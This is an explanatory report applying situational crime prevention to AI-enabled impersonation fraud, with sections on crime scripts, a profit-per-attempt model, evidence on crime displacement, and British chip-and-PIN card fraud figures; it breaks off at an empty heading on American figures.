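# Situational Crime Prevention Applied to AI-Enabled Fraud and Impersonation

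## Situational crime prevention and how AI-enabled fraud works

Situational crime prevention is a criminological approach that tries to prevent a specific crime by changing the immediate setting, so that the crime becomes harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable. Ronald Clarke, its main architect, developed it with colleagues at the British Home Office from the 1970s on. Examples include steering-column locks, ink tags on clothes and car parks that drivers cannot leave without a ticket. The approach assumes that some people are willing to offend. Critics have long complained that it does not address the root causes of crime, and some see its locks and surveillance as a threat to civil liberties. Clarke argues that people's motives are difficult to change, whereas measures such as steering-column locks can prevent theft without changing them.

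Situational crime prevention became known through its use against physical crimes such as car theft. Online fraud and related offences are now as common as all "traditional" crime in England and Wales, according to survey estimates cited by Johnson (2024) in *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention*.

Much AI-enabled fraud is impersonation fraud, in which offenders get money or access by posing as a person or organisation the victim trusts. AI gives them new ways to do this. A deepfake is AI-made audio, image or video that convincingly shows a real or invented person. Voice cloning uses AI to produce new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording. Phishing, which is much older than both, uses messages to trick people into giving up credentials, opening malware or paying, and offenders can now have a chatbot write the messages. Spoofing,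 which means falsifying the sender name, number or address that the recipient sees, doesn't require AI.

### How offenders choose

In the rational choice view, which Clarke developed with the criminologist Derek Cornish in the 1980s, offenders weigh the effort, risk and reward of a crime and go ahead when the balance suits them. These decisions can be quick and badly informed, but prevention only requires that they respond to the setting. Cornish and Clarke separate the long process of becoming willing to commit a type of crime from the choices made while committing it, and situational measures target only the choices made during the crime.

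Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, call the theory's standard offender "predatory", meaning someone who arrives ready to offend, has few scruples and thinks mainly about how to succeed with the least effort and risk. They admit that this picture is crude but defend it as "good enough" for practice, partly because planners who assume a determined opponent are less likely to underestimate how hard prevention will be.

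Organised fraud fits this picture better than it fits the classic theory of fraud, Donald Cressey's "fraud triangle" of the 1950s. Cressey explained fraud by pressure, opportunity and rationalisation, and had in mind trusted employees who took their jobs in good faith and later committed fraud. In *The Liminality of Fraud*, Harding, Cooper and colleagues (2024), some of whom have experience of committing fraud internationally, object that the theory leaves out organised criminals who look for chances to defraud. A gang that rings a bank's customers using a cloned voice is looking for such chances.

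Under Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson's 1979 routine activity theory, a crime happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target come together and no capable guardian is present. A guardian can be a police officer or a security guard, and the College of Policing's guidance for British police, *What is situational crime prevention?*, also counts locks and other devices.

Impersonation fraud complicates the idea of an absent guardian, because the offender often plays the guardian. Harding and colleagues describe how fraudsters pose as the knowledgeable person who guides others through an unfamiliar procedure. For example, a caller claims to be from the victim's bank, reports an attack on the account and talks the victim through moving the money, supposedly to safety. Adding guardians helps little unless the victim can tell a real one from a false one. Out-of-band verification helps the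 victim do this by checking a request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply, such as the phone number printed on a bank card.

Dzuba (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in social engineering*, asks whether an AI system could count as the motivated offender. This question matters little for prevention so far, because a person still wants the money and controls where it goes. Dzuba also concludes that filters and staff training are becoming less effective against AI-written deception. That may be right, but the paper reviews literature and industry reports, several from companies that sell defences, and presents no measurements of its own.

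### The 25 techniques

Clarke turned these ideas into a checklist. The 1992 version had twelve techniques under three strategies: increasing the effort, increasing the risks, and reducing the rewards. By 1997 there were sixteen techniques and a fourth strategy, removing excuses, for people who offend only when they can tell themselves that it doesn't count. The psychologist Richard Wortley then argued that the scheme still neglected conditions that make people want to offend, such as crowding and rude treatment in pubs and prisons. Cornish and Clarke replied in 2003 by adding a fifth strategy, reducing provocations, and giving every strategy five techniques. The one-page grid *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* gives examples of each technique. Nearly all the examples are physical, but each strategy has a counterpart in fraud.

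| Strategy | A technique and example from the grid | A counterpart in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Control tools: disabling stolen phones | A voice-cloning service refuses to copy a voice without the speaker's consent |
| Increase the risks | Reduce anonymity: taxi driver IDs | Banks verify everyone who opens an account, so that a receiving account leads police to a person |
| Reduce the rewards | Deny benefits: ink tags on goods | Banks freeze a reported transfer before the money moves on |
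| Reduce provocations | Discourage imitation: censoring details of how offenders did it | Police warn of a new scam without publishing the wording that worked |
| Remove excuses | Alert conscience: "Shoplifting is stealing" | A bank tells new customers that passing on a stranger's money can be laundering |

Of the five categories of situational prevention, reducing provocations has the weakest counterpart in AI-enabled fraud. This is consistent with Cornish and Clarke's argument that controlling provocations works mainly on people whose readiness to offend is provisional, and has little effect on predatory offenders. Removing excuses has more to offer, because a fraud needs helpers who are not predatory. A money mule, whose account offenders use to receive and pass on stolen money, may half believe that the work is an ordinary job.

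### The script of an impersonation fraud

A crime script is the ordered list of steps an offender must complete to commit a particular crime. Blocking any step stops the crime, so planners use the script to find places to intervene. For example, an offender who wants a company's accounts clerk to send a payment to the wrong account has to find the target, gather material, build a false identity, make contact, persuade the clerk, receive the money and launder it.

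AI makes it much easier to find targets and gather material about them. Dzuba describes offenders using software to search leaked data, social media and job postings for promising targets and for details that make an approach believable. Harding and colleagues report that some organised criminals value personal and company data above quick cash, because they can use it to take out loans in the victim's name, buy goods or attack the victim's employer. A phishing message that yields only a password may therefore be an early step in a larger fraud.

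AI has changed the false identity more than any other part of the fraud. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes complaints to the US Internet Crime Complaint Center, people have manipulated audio and video for decades, but the means of doing it well are now widely available. Offenders make fake profiles in bulk and clone the voices of executives, celebrities and relatives. The FBI describes some flawed fakes, such as online job interviews in which the applicant's lips do not match the voice or a cough on screen has no matching sound, but says such content is getting harder to detect.

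Writing ten thousand emails costs almost nothing, but to make contact the offender still needs a phone line, a social media account, or an address that the mail filter lets through. These gateways belong to companies. The *Fraud Report 2026 press release* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, covers authorised push payment fraud ("authorised fraud" for short), in which the victim is deceived into making the bank transfer personally. It reports that about 66 per cent of cases started online, but these made up only 32 per cent of losses. Phone networks and text messages accounted for 17 per cent of cases and 28 per cent of losses.

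Persuasion used to take the most labour because someone had to hold each conversation. The FBI, in its account of cryptocurrency investment scams, says criminal groups in Southeast Asia have used trafficked people for this work. With AI, the bureau says, scammers can quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs also reports, in *Committee of Supply Debate 2026* (2026), that scammers have used deepfakes of senior executives and officials in live video calls and told victims to transfer funds as a business payment.

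The offender must then collect the money, and AI barely helps with this step. It takes a bank account, a cryptocurrency wallet or a courier. Complaints to the FBI that mentioned both AI and cryptocurrency accounted for $659 million of the $893 million in losses across all complaints that mentioned AI. About 725 American complaints in 2025 concerned couriers who collected gold or cash, with losses of $312 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (The Star, 2026) reports that scammers there have also persuaded victims to buy gold bars and hand them over, because the authorities find gold harder to track.

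AI leaves these last steps unchanged, except that an offender who can get a deepfake past a bank's remote identity check can open receiving accounts without recruiting mules. Otherwise, receiving the money remains slow and expensive, and frauds that begin in very different ways depend on this stage. That makes it a promising place for a measure that AI cannot easily weaken, though cryptocurrency lets offenders avoid banks for part of the route.

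### Profit per attempt

A simple model puts the offender's weighing into numbers. The expected profit from one attempt is

p × R × (1 − r) − c − q × F

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, R the payout, r the share of the payout that banks or police block or recover, c the cost of the attempt, q the chance of punishment and F what punishment would cost the offender. Increasing the effort raises c or lowers p. Increasing the risks raises q, and reducing the rewards lowers R or raises r. Removing excuses and reducing provocations have no term of their own, because they work on whether a person is willing to make the calculation at all.

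The figures below are illustrative and leave out punishment, which is an acceptable simplification when offenders work from abroad. In its threat assessment for the British government's fraud strategy, the National Assessment Centre (2026) finds an international element in most fraud against the UK.

| Illustrative case | p | R | r | c | Profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.5% | $1,000 | 0 | $10 | −$5.00 |
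| AI cuts the cost | 0.5% | $1,000 | 0 | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| The same, and banks recover 60% | 0.5% | $1,000 | 60% | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| AI cuts the cost, a check cuts success tenfold, no recovery | 0.05% | $1,000 | 0 | $0.50 | $0 |

If a successful fraud brings in $1,000, an offender who spends $10 per attempt has to fool one target in 100 to break even. At $0.50 per attempt, one in 2,000 is enough. Cheaper attempts therefore make existing fraud more profitable and also make it worth approaching people whom offenders would previously have left alone.

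They also make it hard for recovery alone to eliminate the profit. With costs at $0.50 and p still at 0.5 per cent, banks would have to stop 90 per cent of the money before the profit vanished. But the effects of recovery and checks multiply. A check that cuts success only fourfold, combined with 60 per cent recovery, brings the profit to zero, as the tenfold check does alone. A refund from a bank's own funds compensates the victim but leaves r unchanged, because the offender keeps the money.

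The model leaves out several factors. AI may raise p as well as lower c, if a cloned voice convinces people whom a stranger's voice would not. Fraud rings also have fixed costs, such as software and recruiting mules, which they spread over many attempts. Offenders who are blocked may turn to another target or method, which criminologists call displacement, but the model covers only one method at a time. For very large thefts, such as the €95 million cloned-voice theft from the Italian private bank Fideuram in 2026, the cost of an attempt is negligible compared with the sum stolen, so prevention has to work through p, r or the threat of punishment.

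### Why nobody has a good count

The FBI's report for 2025 was its first to count AI-related complaints. It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 2.2 per cent of about a million complaints and 4.3 per cent of $20.9 billion in losses. A complaint is counted as AI-related if it contains a reference to AI, so the figures can miss a victim who never suspected a cloned voice and include one whose fake investment was a fund that claimed to trade with AI. Only 803 of the 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints mentioned AI, but a person reading a fluent email cannot know whether a person or AI wrote it. The FBI infers that many victims do not realise AI was involved, pointing to the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses. The inference is plausible, but the gap would be the same if most of those scammers had used no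 AI.

Police are often no better able than victims to tell whether a fraud used AI. Singapore's home affairs ministry told parliament in *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026) that police do not track such reports. Identifying AI-made content usually takes detailed forensic work, which an investigation may not need and which may be inconclusive. Hong Kong's police began keeping separate figures on deepfake fraud in 2023, and the Hong Kong government reported three cases up to the end of May 2024. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026), police recorded none among 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026. They keep no AI breakdown for blackmail because, according to the Hong Kong government's *Regulating use of AI-generated synthetic content*,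 AI is a tool and not a category of crime. Hong Kong's figure of zero and the United States' figure of 22,364 measure different things. In Britain, the City of London Police report growing use of AI by fraudsters in their 2025/26 assessment, but they too rely on what victims tell them.

Anyone testing a preventive measure therefore mostly has to track the total for a type of fraud, whether or not AI was involved. Recent totals have moved in different directions. UK Finance reports that impersonation of banks, police and other organisations fell again in 2025, with losses down 12 per cent and cases down 11 per cent. In Singapore, total scam cases fell from more than 50,000 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, the first drop in eight years, but reported cases of scammers posing as government officials more than doubled to over 3,000, with an average loss above S$72,000.

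## How much physical crime moves elsewhere when it is blocked

Some of Singapore's scammers may have switched from other scams to posing as government officials, or other scams may have fallen and impersonation risen for separate reasons. Nobody can tell from the totals which happened. The same uncertainty applies to any measure against fraud, because a bank's losses can fall when offenders have only moved on to another bank's customers. Criminologists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in burglary, car theft and street drug dealing.

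### Six kinds of displacement

Displacement means that offenders respond to a block by changing the place, time, target, method or type of crime, or that new offenders replace them. All six forms can happen in fraud.

| Type | What changes | An example in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The place | A gang stops calling people in Britain and calls people in Ireland |
| Temporal | The time | Callers wait for the weekend, when a bank has fewer fraud staff on duty |
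| Target | The victim or object | Scammers leave a bank that delays suspicious payments for one that does not |
| Tactical | The method | Text messages give way to phone calls in a cloned voice |
| Offence | The type of crime | A fraud gang turns to blackmail |
| Offender | The person | Police arrest one gang and another starts calling the same victims |

The criminologists Robert Barr and Ken Pease called displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the old one, and malign when it does more. For example, if a gang stops committing thousands of small card thefts and instead steals the life savings of fifty people, the displacement is malign even though the number of cases has fallen.

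The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among places, targets or times that the measure did not cover. Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd, who named it in 1994, suggested that offenders may overestimate how far a measure reaches, or may decide that the remaining opportunities are no longer worth the effort. One measure can produce both displacement and diffusion.

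Adaptation is the slower change in methods across a whole population of offenders. A burglar who finds the back gate locked and tries a front window has switched tactics. Adaptation has occurred if most burglars in the country work differently ten years later, including many who never came across a locked gate.

### Steering locks on some cars and on all of them

A steering-column lock stops a thief from steering a car without its key. West Germany and Britain both adopted the lock, but only West Germany extended it to cars already on the road. Its regulations required an anti-theft device on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961 and on existing ones by the end of June 1962. The British government negotiated a voluntary agreement with manufacturers, who fitted locks to new models from January 1970 and to all new cars from January 1971.

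*Crime As Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976), a Home Office study, compared cars taken in London in 1969 and 1973. It sampled the last 20 cars recorded as stolen and the last 20 recorded as taken without authority in each of 23 police divisions. Cars up to three years old fell from 20.9 per cent of the sample in 1969 to 5.1 per cent in 1973, although their share of cars on the road had grown slightly. Among commercial vehicles and motorcycles, which had no comparable lock requirement, the share of new ones rose from 19 to 22.5 per cent. The locks are therefore the most likely cause of the fall among new cars.

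The risk to a new car fell to about a third of its earlier level, but the risk to an older car nearly doubled. Overall, London police recorded about 80 per cent more vehicle thefts and takings in 1974 than in 1970. Vehicle theft was rising fast, so some of the extra risk to older cars would have come anyway, and Mayhew's team attributed only part of it to thieves looking for easier targets.

They also worked out how long offenders could keep switching to cars without locks. In 1973, when 37 per cent of London's cars had locks, offenders took one in 32 of those without. By 1980, when about 81 per cent would have locks, offenders would need to take one in 13 of the rest to get as many cars. The researchers doubted that owners or insurers would put up with that. Their lesson for police was that protecting part of a class of property brings little overall benefit while equally attractive property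 nearby is unprotected.

Much like the maker of the new cars, a bank that introduces a check its competitors lack protects its own customers but may not reduce total fraud nationwide.

The fall in West German car theft was smaller than first reported. Mayhew's team put it at 62 per cent between 1960 and 1963. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, traced that figure to a change in counting, as the police had included motorcycles in 1960 but not in 1963. For all motor vehicles, the drop was 20 per cent. Even so, the theft rate per registered vehicle kept falling for about six years, and for cars and other four-wheeled vehicles it fell through the 1970s.

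West German thieves did switch to mopeds and motorcycles, which made up 70 per cent of the country's vehicle thefts by 1980. The locks were probably easier to break on handlebars, a thief could wheel a locked motorcycle away, and the rules exempted the slowest mopeds. Motorcycle theft then fell steeply after a law made riders wear helmets, which a thief acting on impulse is unlikely to have, but car theft did not rise again. Webb reads this as support for the idea that universal locks had broken young people's habit of stealing cars.

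In Britain the benefit of the locks came late and unevenly. Vehicle theft levelled off only after 1980, rising from 169 to 204 per 100,000 vehicles over the following decade, while theft from inside vehicles doubled. A growing share of stolen cars was also never recovered. Webb infers that the locks discouraged people who wanted a ride home more than people who stole cars for money, though insurance fraud by owners may explain some of the missing cars.

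Electronic immobilisers, which stop a car's engine from starting without the right key, worked better than earlier security. They reached some regions of Australia and Canada before others, and Farrell and Brown (2015) report that car theft fell earlier where they arrived first. Farrell and Brown also note that attempted thefts fell later than completed ones, as one would expect if thieves kept trying for a while before giving up.

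### Measuring how much crime moved

To say how much of a gain displacement has cancelled, an evaluator needs crime counts from three places: the area where the measure applied, a buffer next to it where displaced crime would most likely go, and a control area that neither the measure nor the displaced offenders reached. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson combined these in 2003 into the weighted displacement quotient. The formula, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, is

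WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

where R is the count in the treated area, D the count in the buffer and C the count in the control, each before (b) and after (a) the measure. Dividing by the control removes changes that happened everywhere.

Suppose crimes in the treated area fall from 200 to 120, crimes in the buffer rise from 100 to 110, and the control stays at 1,000. The top of the fraction is 0.110 − 0.100 = 0.010, and the bottom is 0.120 − 0.200 = −0.080. The quotient is −0.125, so an eighth of the gain was lost. The measure prevented 80 crimes in the treated area, but 10 more happened in the buffer, for a net reduction of 70.

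A positive quotient points to diffusion of benefits. A quotient between 0 and −1 means displacement has cancelled part of the gain, and one below −1 means it has more than cancelled it. The quotient also depends on the control area. If crime there had risen from 1,000 to 1,100 in the same period, the buffer's extra ten crimes would only have matched the general trend, and the quotient would be zero.

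The lost eighth in this example might also be noise, because counts of around 100 commonly differ by ten or more from one period to the next by chance. The quotient has no confidence interval to show this uncertainty. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler, 2018) therefore proposes a statistic based on differences between counts, which allows a confidence interval.

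The three counts don't have to come from places. For a measure against scam texts, the treated group could be frauds that begin with a text, and the buffer could be frauds that begin with a call. The control is harder to choose, because it has to be a kind of fraud that the displaced offenders leave alone, and a gang that can no longer send texts might turn to almost anything. If some of them turn to the control fraud, its count rises and the measure looks more effective than it was.

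### What reviews of the evidence found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) gives the most complete count of displacement. It covers 102 evaluations of situational measures, in which evaluators checked 572 times for a particular kind of displacement or diffusion. They saw displacement in 26 per cent of these checks, diffusion in 27 per cent, and neither in close to half. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type. The row without spatial checks is a sum of the others.

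| Type | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |
| All except spatial | 300 | 84 (28%) | 52 (17%) |

Criminologists often cite the overall result as evidence that crime does not simply move. That conclusion holds up well for geography. Nearly half the checks were for crime moving to a neighbouring area, and in those, diffusion was clearly more common than displacement. For every other type in the table, evaluators saw displacement more often than diffusion. The table has no figures for offender displacement.

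In fraud, most switching is of target or method, so the rows that matter most have thin evidence. Only 49 of the checks, or 9 per cent, concerned method. They found displacement 22 per cent of the time, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 36 per cent. Guerette and Bowers also judged that most of those evaluations were poorly designed to detect a change of method. The figures show how often evaluators saw displacement, but not how much crime moved.

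A smaller group of 13 studies had enough data to measure the size of displacement using the weighted displacement quotient. When crime moved to nearby areas in these studies, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction in the target area. Earlier reviews also suggested that displacement is limited. In 1993, John Eck found that only three of 33 studies reported substantial displacement, and in 1994 René Hesseling found none in 40 per cent of 55 studies, although neither searched the literature systematically.

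Bowers and colleagues evaluated gates that closed off the alleys behind English houses. Burglary in the area fell substantially, although after a delay burglars began to break in more often through the front. An evaluator who stopped counting early would have missed this change of method, and one who counted only break-ins through the front would have thought the gates had failed.

Most evaluators treat displacement as an afterthought, but Weisburd's team designed a study around it in Jersey City, New Jersey, published in 2006. Randomised trials had already shown that police can cut crime by concentrating on small hot spots (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010, *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*), and the obvious objection was that the crime would move nearby. Police cracked down on a street drug market and a prostitution market while the researchers watched the surrounding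 blocks, where crime and disorder also fell. In interviews, offenders said one reason they stayed put was the danger of working on ground that other offenders controlled.

Later meta-analyses, which pool effect sizes instead of counting findings, reached similar results for interventions aimed at particular places. In 2011, Bowers and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations of policing in small areas and found diffusion at least as likely as displacement. In 2012, Anthony Braga and colleagues found a small but statistically significant diffusion effect across 13 studies of hot-spot policing, and Johnson and colleagues got a similar result for situational measures. The three reviews share some studies, so they are not independent. All three measured movement between neighbouring areas.

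The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that evaluators cannot see offenders who leave for another jurisdiction or take up crimes that police rarely detect, such as internet fraud. Studies of physical crime may therefore have missed some displacement into internet fraud.

The case closest to fraud in these reviews comes from Sweden, before the internet. New identification rules for people cashing cheques greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no rise in a range of other crimes the same offenders might have turned to. This is encouraging, but cheque forgers then had very different alternatives from a gang with a call centre.

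### Whether fraud moves more easily

According to the Center, blocked crime is most likely to move elsewhere when offenders are strongly motivated, know other targets and methods well, and have other opportunities close by. Organised fraud meets all three conditions. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely than opportunists to look for a substitute. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43 per cent said they would look for another target after a setback. A gang that has to pay rent, wages and suppliers has more reason than a burglar to carry on.

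Much of the evidence that little crime moves elsewhere also depends on distance. Offenders prefer areas they know, and they are less likely to move the farther away the alternative is. After police and street closures disrupted a prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up, partly because the next market was too far away. A caller in a scam compound can target another country by switching to a new list of phone numbers, and faces no rival gang controlling the new territory.

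Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues (2026) point out in *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* that offenders learn by imitation and communication, so a technique that works for one group can soon spread to others through online networks. They add that criminals now sell tools and services to one another, which lets people attempt crimes they previously could not have committed.

Switching to another type of crime still takes skill, tools and contacts. Farrell and Birks (2018), in *Did cybercrime cause the crime drop?*, argue against the popular idea that burglary and car theft fell because criminals had gone online. Burglary and theft in the United States had been falling since the early 1980s, but in 1993 only about 2 per cent of Americans had used the internet. Phone theft also rose while other street crime fell, which is odd if street thieves were leaving for the internet. And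 they find it implausible that teenagers who were good at joyriding took up phishing, which needs different abilities and equipment.

This argument is persuasive for car thieves, but less so for a gang that already sends fake bank texts and is considering fake bank calls, because the story, the victims and the launderers stay the same. Farrell and Birks themselves think such switching is most plausible in fraud, provided that offenders see the opportunity and acquire the skills. AI makes some of those skills easier to acquire. For example, a gang that could not find fluent English speakers for its phone lines can use a cloned voice.

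The profit model from the previous section can include the cost of switching methods. If a new method costs S to set up and then earns π per attempt, the switch pays for itself after S/π attempts. If S is $9,000 and π is $4.50, as in the earlier example in which AI had cut costs, that takes 2,000 attempts. A gang that manages 20 attempts a day needs 100 days, during which police or banks may interrupt it. A gang whose software makes 2,000 attempts a day recovers the money in one day. These figures are illustrative, but by the same reasoning automation should increase displacement even if learning a new method costs as much as before.

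How much crime moves also depends on which step is blocked. If a phone company stops scam texts, the gang keeps its money mules, cryptocurrency wallets and victim lists, and needs only another way to contact victims. Blocking the accounts that receive the stolen money would affect frauds that begin by text, call or video, so it is closer to the West German approach of securing every car. It would still leave couriers and cryptocurrency available, much as the West German rules left slow mopeds unsecured.

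### Changes that no block causes

Every change of method described so far has been a reaction to an obstacle. Hammocks and colleagues argue that this is only one of four ways in which crime opportunities evolve. They borrow the scheme from biology, where it describes how new species form. They track methods of offending instead of individual offenders, so the people using a new method need not be the ones who used the old one.

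In their terms, pressure-driven change is the familiar kind and includes displacement, such as the move to online card fraud after chip cards made stolen cards harder to use in shops, or the spread of synthetic cannabinoids after laws restricted cannabis. Space-driven change comes from lasting differences between places. For example, burglars in Florida have approached riverside houses by boat, while burglars in British suburbs have stood on wheelie bins to climb over fences.

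In utility-motivated change, nothing blocks offenders and the setting stays the same, but they find a tool or technique that brings more money, or less work or risk. Phishing has largely developed this way since 1995, when a program called AOHell automated the theft of passwords from customers of the internet provider AOL. Offenders later added spoofed websites, and then messages aimed at particular people. In attraction-led change, offenders choose to move into a neighbouring setting, as drug dealers did when they began selling through online markets. Some thieves have moved in the other direction and now threaten cryptocurrency owners in person, because violence gets around a wallet's digital security. One such robbery in 2025 brought in $11 million.

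Real cases often mix displacement with responses to new opportunities. When immobilisers made cars hard to start without a key, thieves responded by fishing for keys through letterboxes with a hook on a pole. Manufacturers then gave thieves a better opportunity by introducing keyless entry, which let criminals relay the signal from a fob inside the house.

If cloned-voice calls increase in the year after banks tighten their checks on emailed payment requests, the increase may be displacement, or it may have happened anyway because voice cloning became cheap that year. To tell which, researchers can compare banks or countries that tightened their checks with others that did not. If cloned-voice calls rose equally in both groups, the checks did not cause the rise.

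The framework sorts cases, and its evidence is a set of historical examples that the researchers chose to illustrate it. It does not estimate how common each kind of change is. To make such an estimate, the researchers say, police would need to automatically extract details of how crimes were committed from the free text of crime reports. They also acknowledge that a blocked opportunity may disappear, since some forms of crime have died out when the conditions that supported them ended.

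For cybercrime, the evidence is mostly about which techniques might apply. Ho, Ko and Mazerolle (2022), in *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes*, reviewed 352 articles from computer science, criminal justice and criminology. Most of the research used only a few of the 25 techniques and seldom explained how a technique would reduce the opportunity for a given crime. Without that explanation, an evaluator cannot tell which step of a crime script a measure blocks or where to look for the offenders afterwards. In October 2026, Hammocks and colleagues still listed as future work the question of whether situational measures prevent new methods of crime from developing or only delay them.

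## Chip cards and strong payment authentication

Payment cards provide an unusually long record of what offenders do after a security measure blocks them. British banks have counted card fraud by type since 1991, and have since added a chip that makes cards hard to copy and, later, a second proof of identity for online payments. The figures show how fraud changed after each measure, but they are weaker evidence of why it changed.

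### How a chip stops copying

The magnetic stripe on a card holds the same data for every payment. An offender who reads the stripe once, for example with a device hidden in a cash machine, can write the data onto a blank card and spend the victim's money. By 2000, British losses to counterfeit cards were more than 22 times their 1991 level, according to Levi and Handley (2002).

A chip contains a secret key that never leaves the card. For each payment, the chip uses this key to compute a new code, which the bank checks. An offender who records the code from one payment cannot use it for another. In *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, Hayashi (2025) calls reuse of the information "virtually impossible".

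The PIN, not the chip, verifies that the person holding the card owns it. Britain introduced the two together. American banks issued credit cards with a chip but no PIN, and in 2018 the card networks also stopped requiring a signature.

The chip also gives no protection when no terminal reads it. Chip cards kept their magnetic stripe to work in older terminals, so offenders could still use a copied stripe in countries without chip terminals. Websites ask only for details printed on the card, and remote-purchase fraud, in which an offender uses stolen card details to buy something online, by phone or by post, also remained possible.

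### Counterfeiting in Britain

Britain began issuing chip cards in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006 (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, 2018). EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, is the technical standard for chip cards. PINs became compulsory in shops with chip terminals on 14 February 2006 (Pinsent Masons, *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*, 2006). APACS was the British banks' payments association.

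The table gives losses on British cards in millions of pounds. The figures up to 2008 come from the trade publication Electronic Payments International. The 2010 figures come from PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* (2011) and King's *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (2019). Later figures come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2016 | 2025 |
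|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 47.6 | 36.9 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 44.2 | 96.3 | 109.8 |
| Remote purchases | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 226.9 | 432.3 | 423.5 |

Counterfeit fraud fell by a quarter in 2005 and then rose until 2008, when it was well above its level before the rollout. The vast majority of the 2008 losses came from criminals who stole card details in Britain and used magnetic-stripe copies in countries without chips, according to APACS figures in The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009). *UK card fraud on the rise* cites a 2007 APACS figure that fraud abroad had risen 126 per cent in twelve months.

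This is a clear case of spatial displacement, because the offenders had the same data and made the same copies but used them in a different country. It lasted until other countries had installed chip terminals. By 2025 counterfeit losses were 96 per cent below those of 2004, as one would expect once nearly every terminal reads chips. Leaving even one type of terminal unprotected can matter a great deal. Australian shops moved to chips in 2013 and 2014, but cash machines had until the end of 2016, and King reports that counterfeit fraud rose in between because offenders could still use copied cards at the machines.

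Losses on lost and stolen cards more than halved between 2004 and 2010 but had returned almost to their 2004 level by 2025, partly because thieves learned to get the PIN along with the card. Finextra's *UK card fraud losses rise as crooks go back to basics* (2013) attributes a 14 per cent rise in all card fraud in 2012 to crude methods such as watching people type their PINs at cash machines. Card spending has grown, so the risk per pound spent is lower than these totals suggest. Total card fraud fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025, according to UK Finance.

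### Did chips push fraud online?

Remote-purchase fraud in the UK rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005, while card fraud as a whole fell. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports that the payments association APACS believed the success of chip and PIN cards had forced fraudsters to move.

But remote fraud was growing before chips arrived. Levi and Handley put its level in 2000 at 142 times that of 1991, when it was very low. Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, gives APACS estimates of £29.3 million for 1999 and £116.4 million for 2003. The question is how much the chip sped up this growth.

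The estimated amount of displacement depends heavily on the assumed trend in remote losses. Between 2004 and 2006, losses on counterfeit, lost and stolen cards fell by £77 million, while remote losses rose by £62 million. If the whole rise was displacement, it cancelled 80 per cent of the gain. However, remote losses had grown by about 16 per cent a year between 2001 and 2004, and at that rate they would have reached about £204 million in 2006. They actually reached £213 million, so on this assumption displacement cancelled only about 11 per cent of the gain.

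Online shopping was also growing quickly. The Global Treasurer reports that its value rose 524 per cent between 2001 and 2008, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion, while remote-purchase fraud rose 243 per cent. According to APACS figures on the trade site Home of Direct Commerce, remote fraud fell from 0.7 per cent of remote sales in 2004 to 0.5 per cent in 2006, in the middle of the rollout. At the 2004 rate, losses in 2006 would have been about £300 million.

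Fraud per pound spent on remote purchases fell while chip cards were spreading. This rules out the simplest version of the displacement claim, in which large numbers of fraudsters moved into online shopping and made it more dangerous. Some displacement could still have occurred, because the rate might have fallen further if counterfeiters had not moved online. Retailers were learning to screen orders and millions of ordinary shoppers were starting to shop online, both of which push the rate down.

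Remote losses fell by 31 per cent in the two years after 2008. PYMNTS credits several industry initiatives, including wider use of online passwords such as Mastercard SecureCode. Steven Murdoch and other security researchers at Cambridge had doubts about such figures, because the totals cover only losses to banks and merchants. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, notes that one bank's terms made customers responsible for every use of its online password. If banks passed costs on in this way, recorded losses could fall while customers lost more.

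### The American figures

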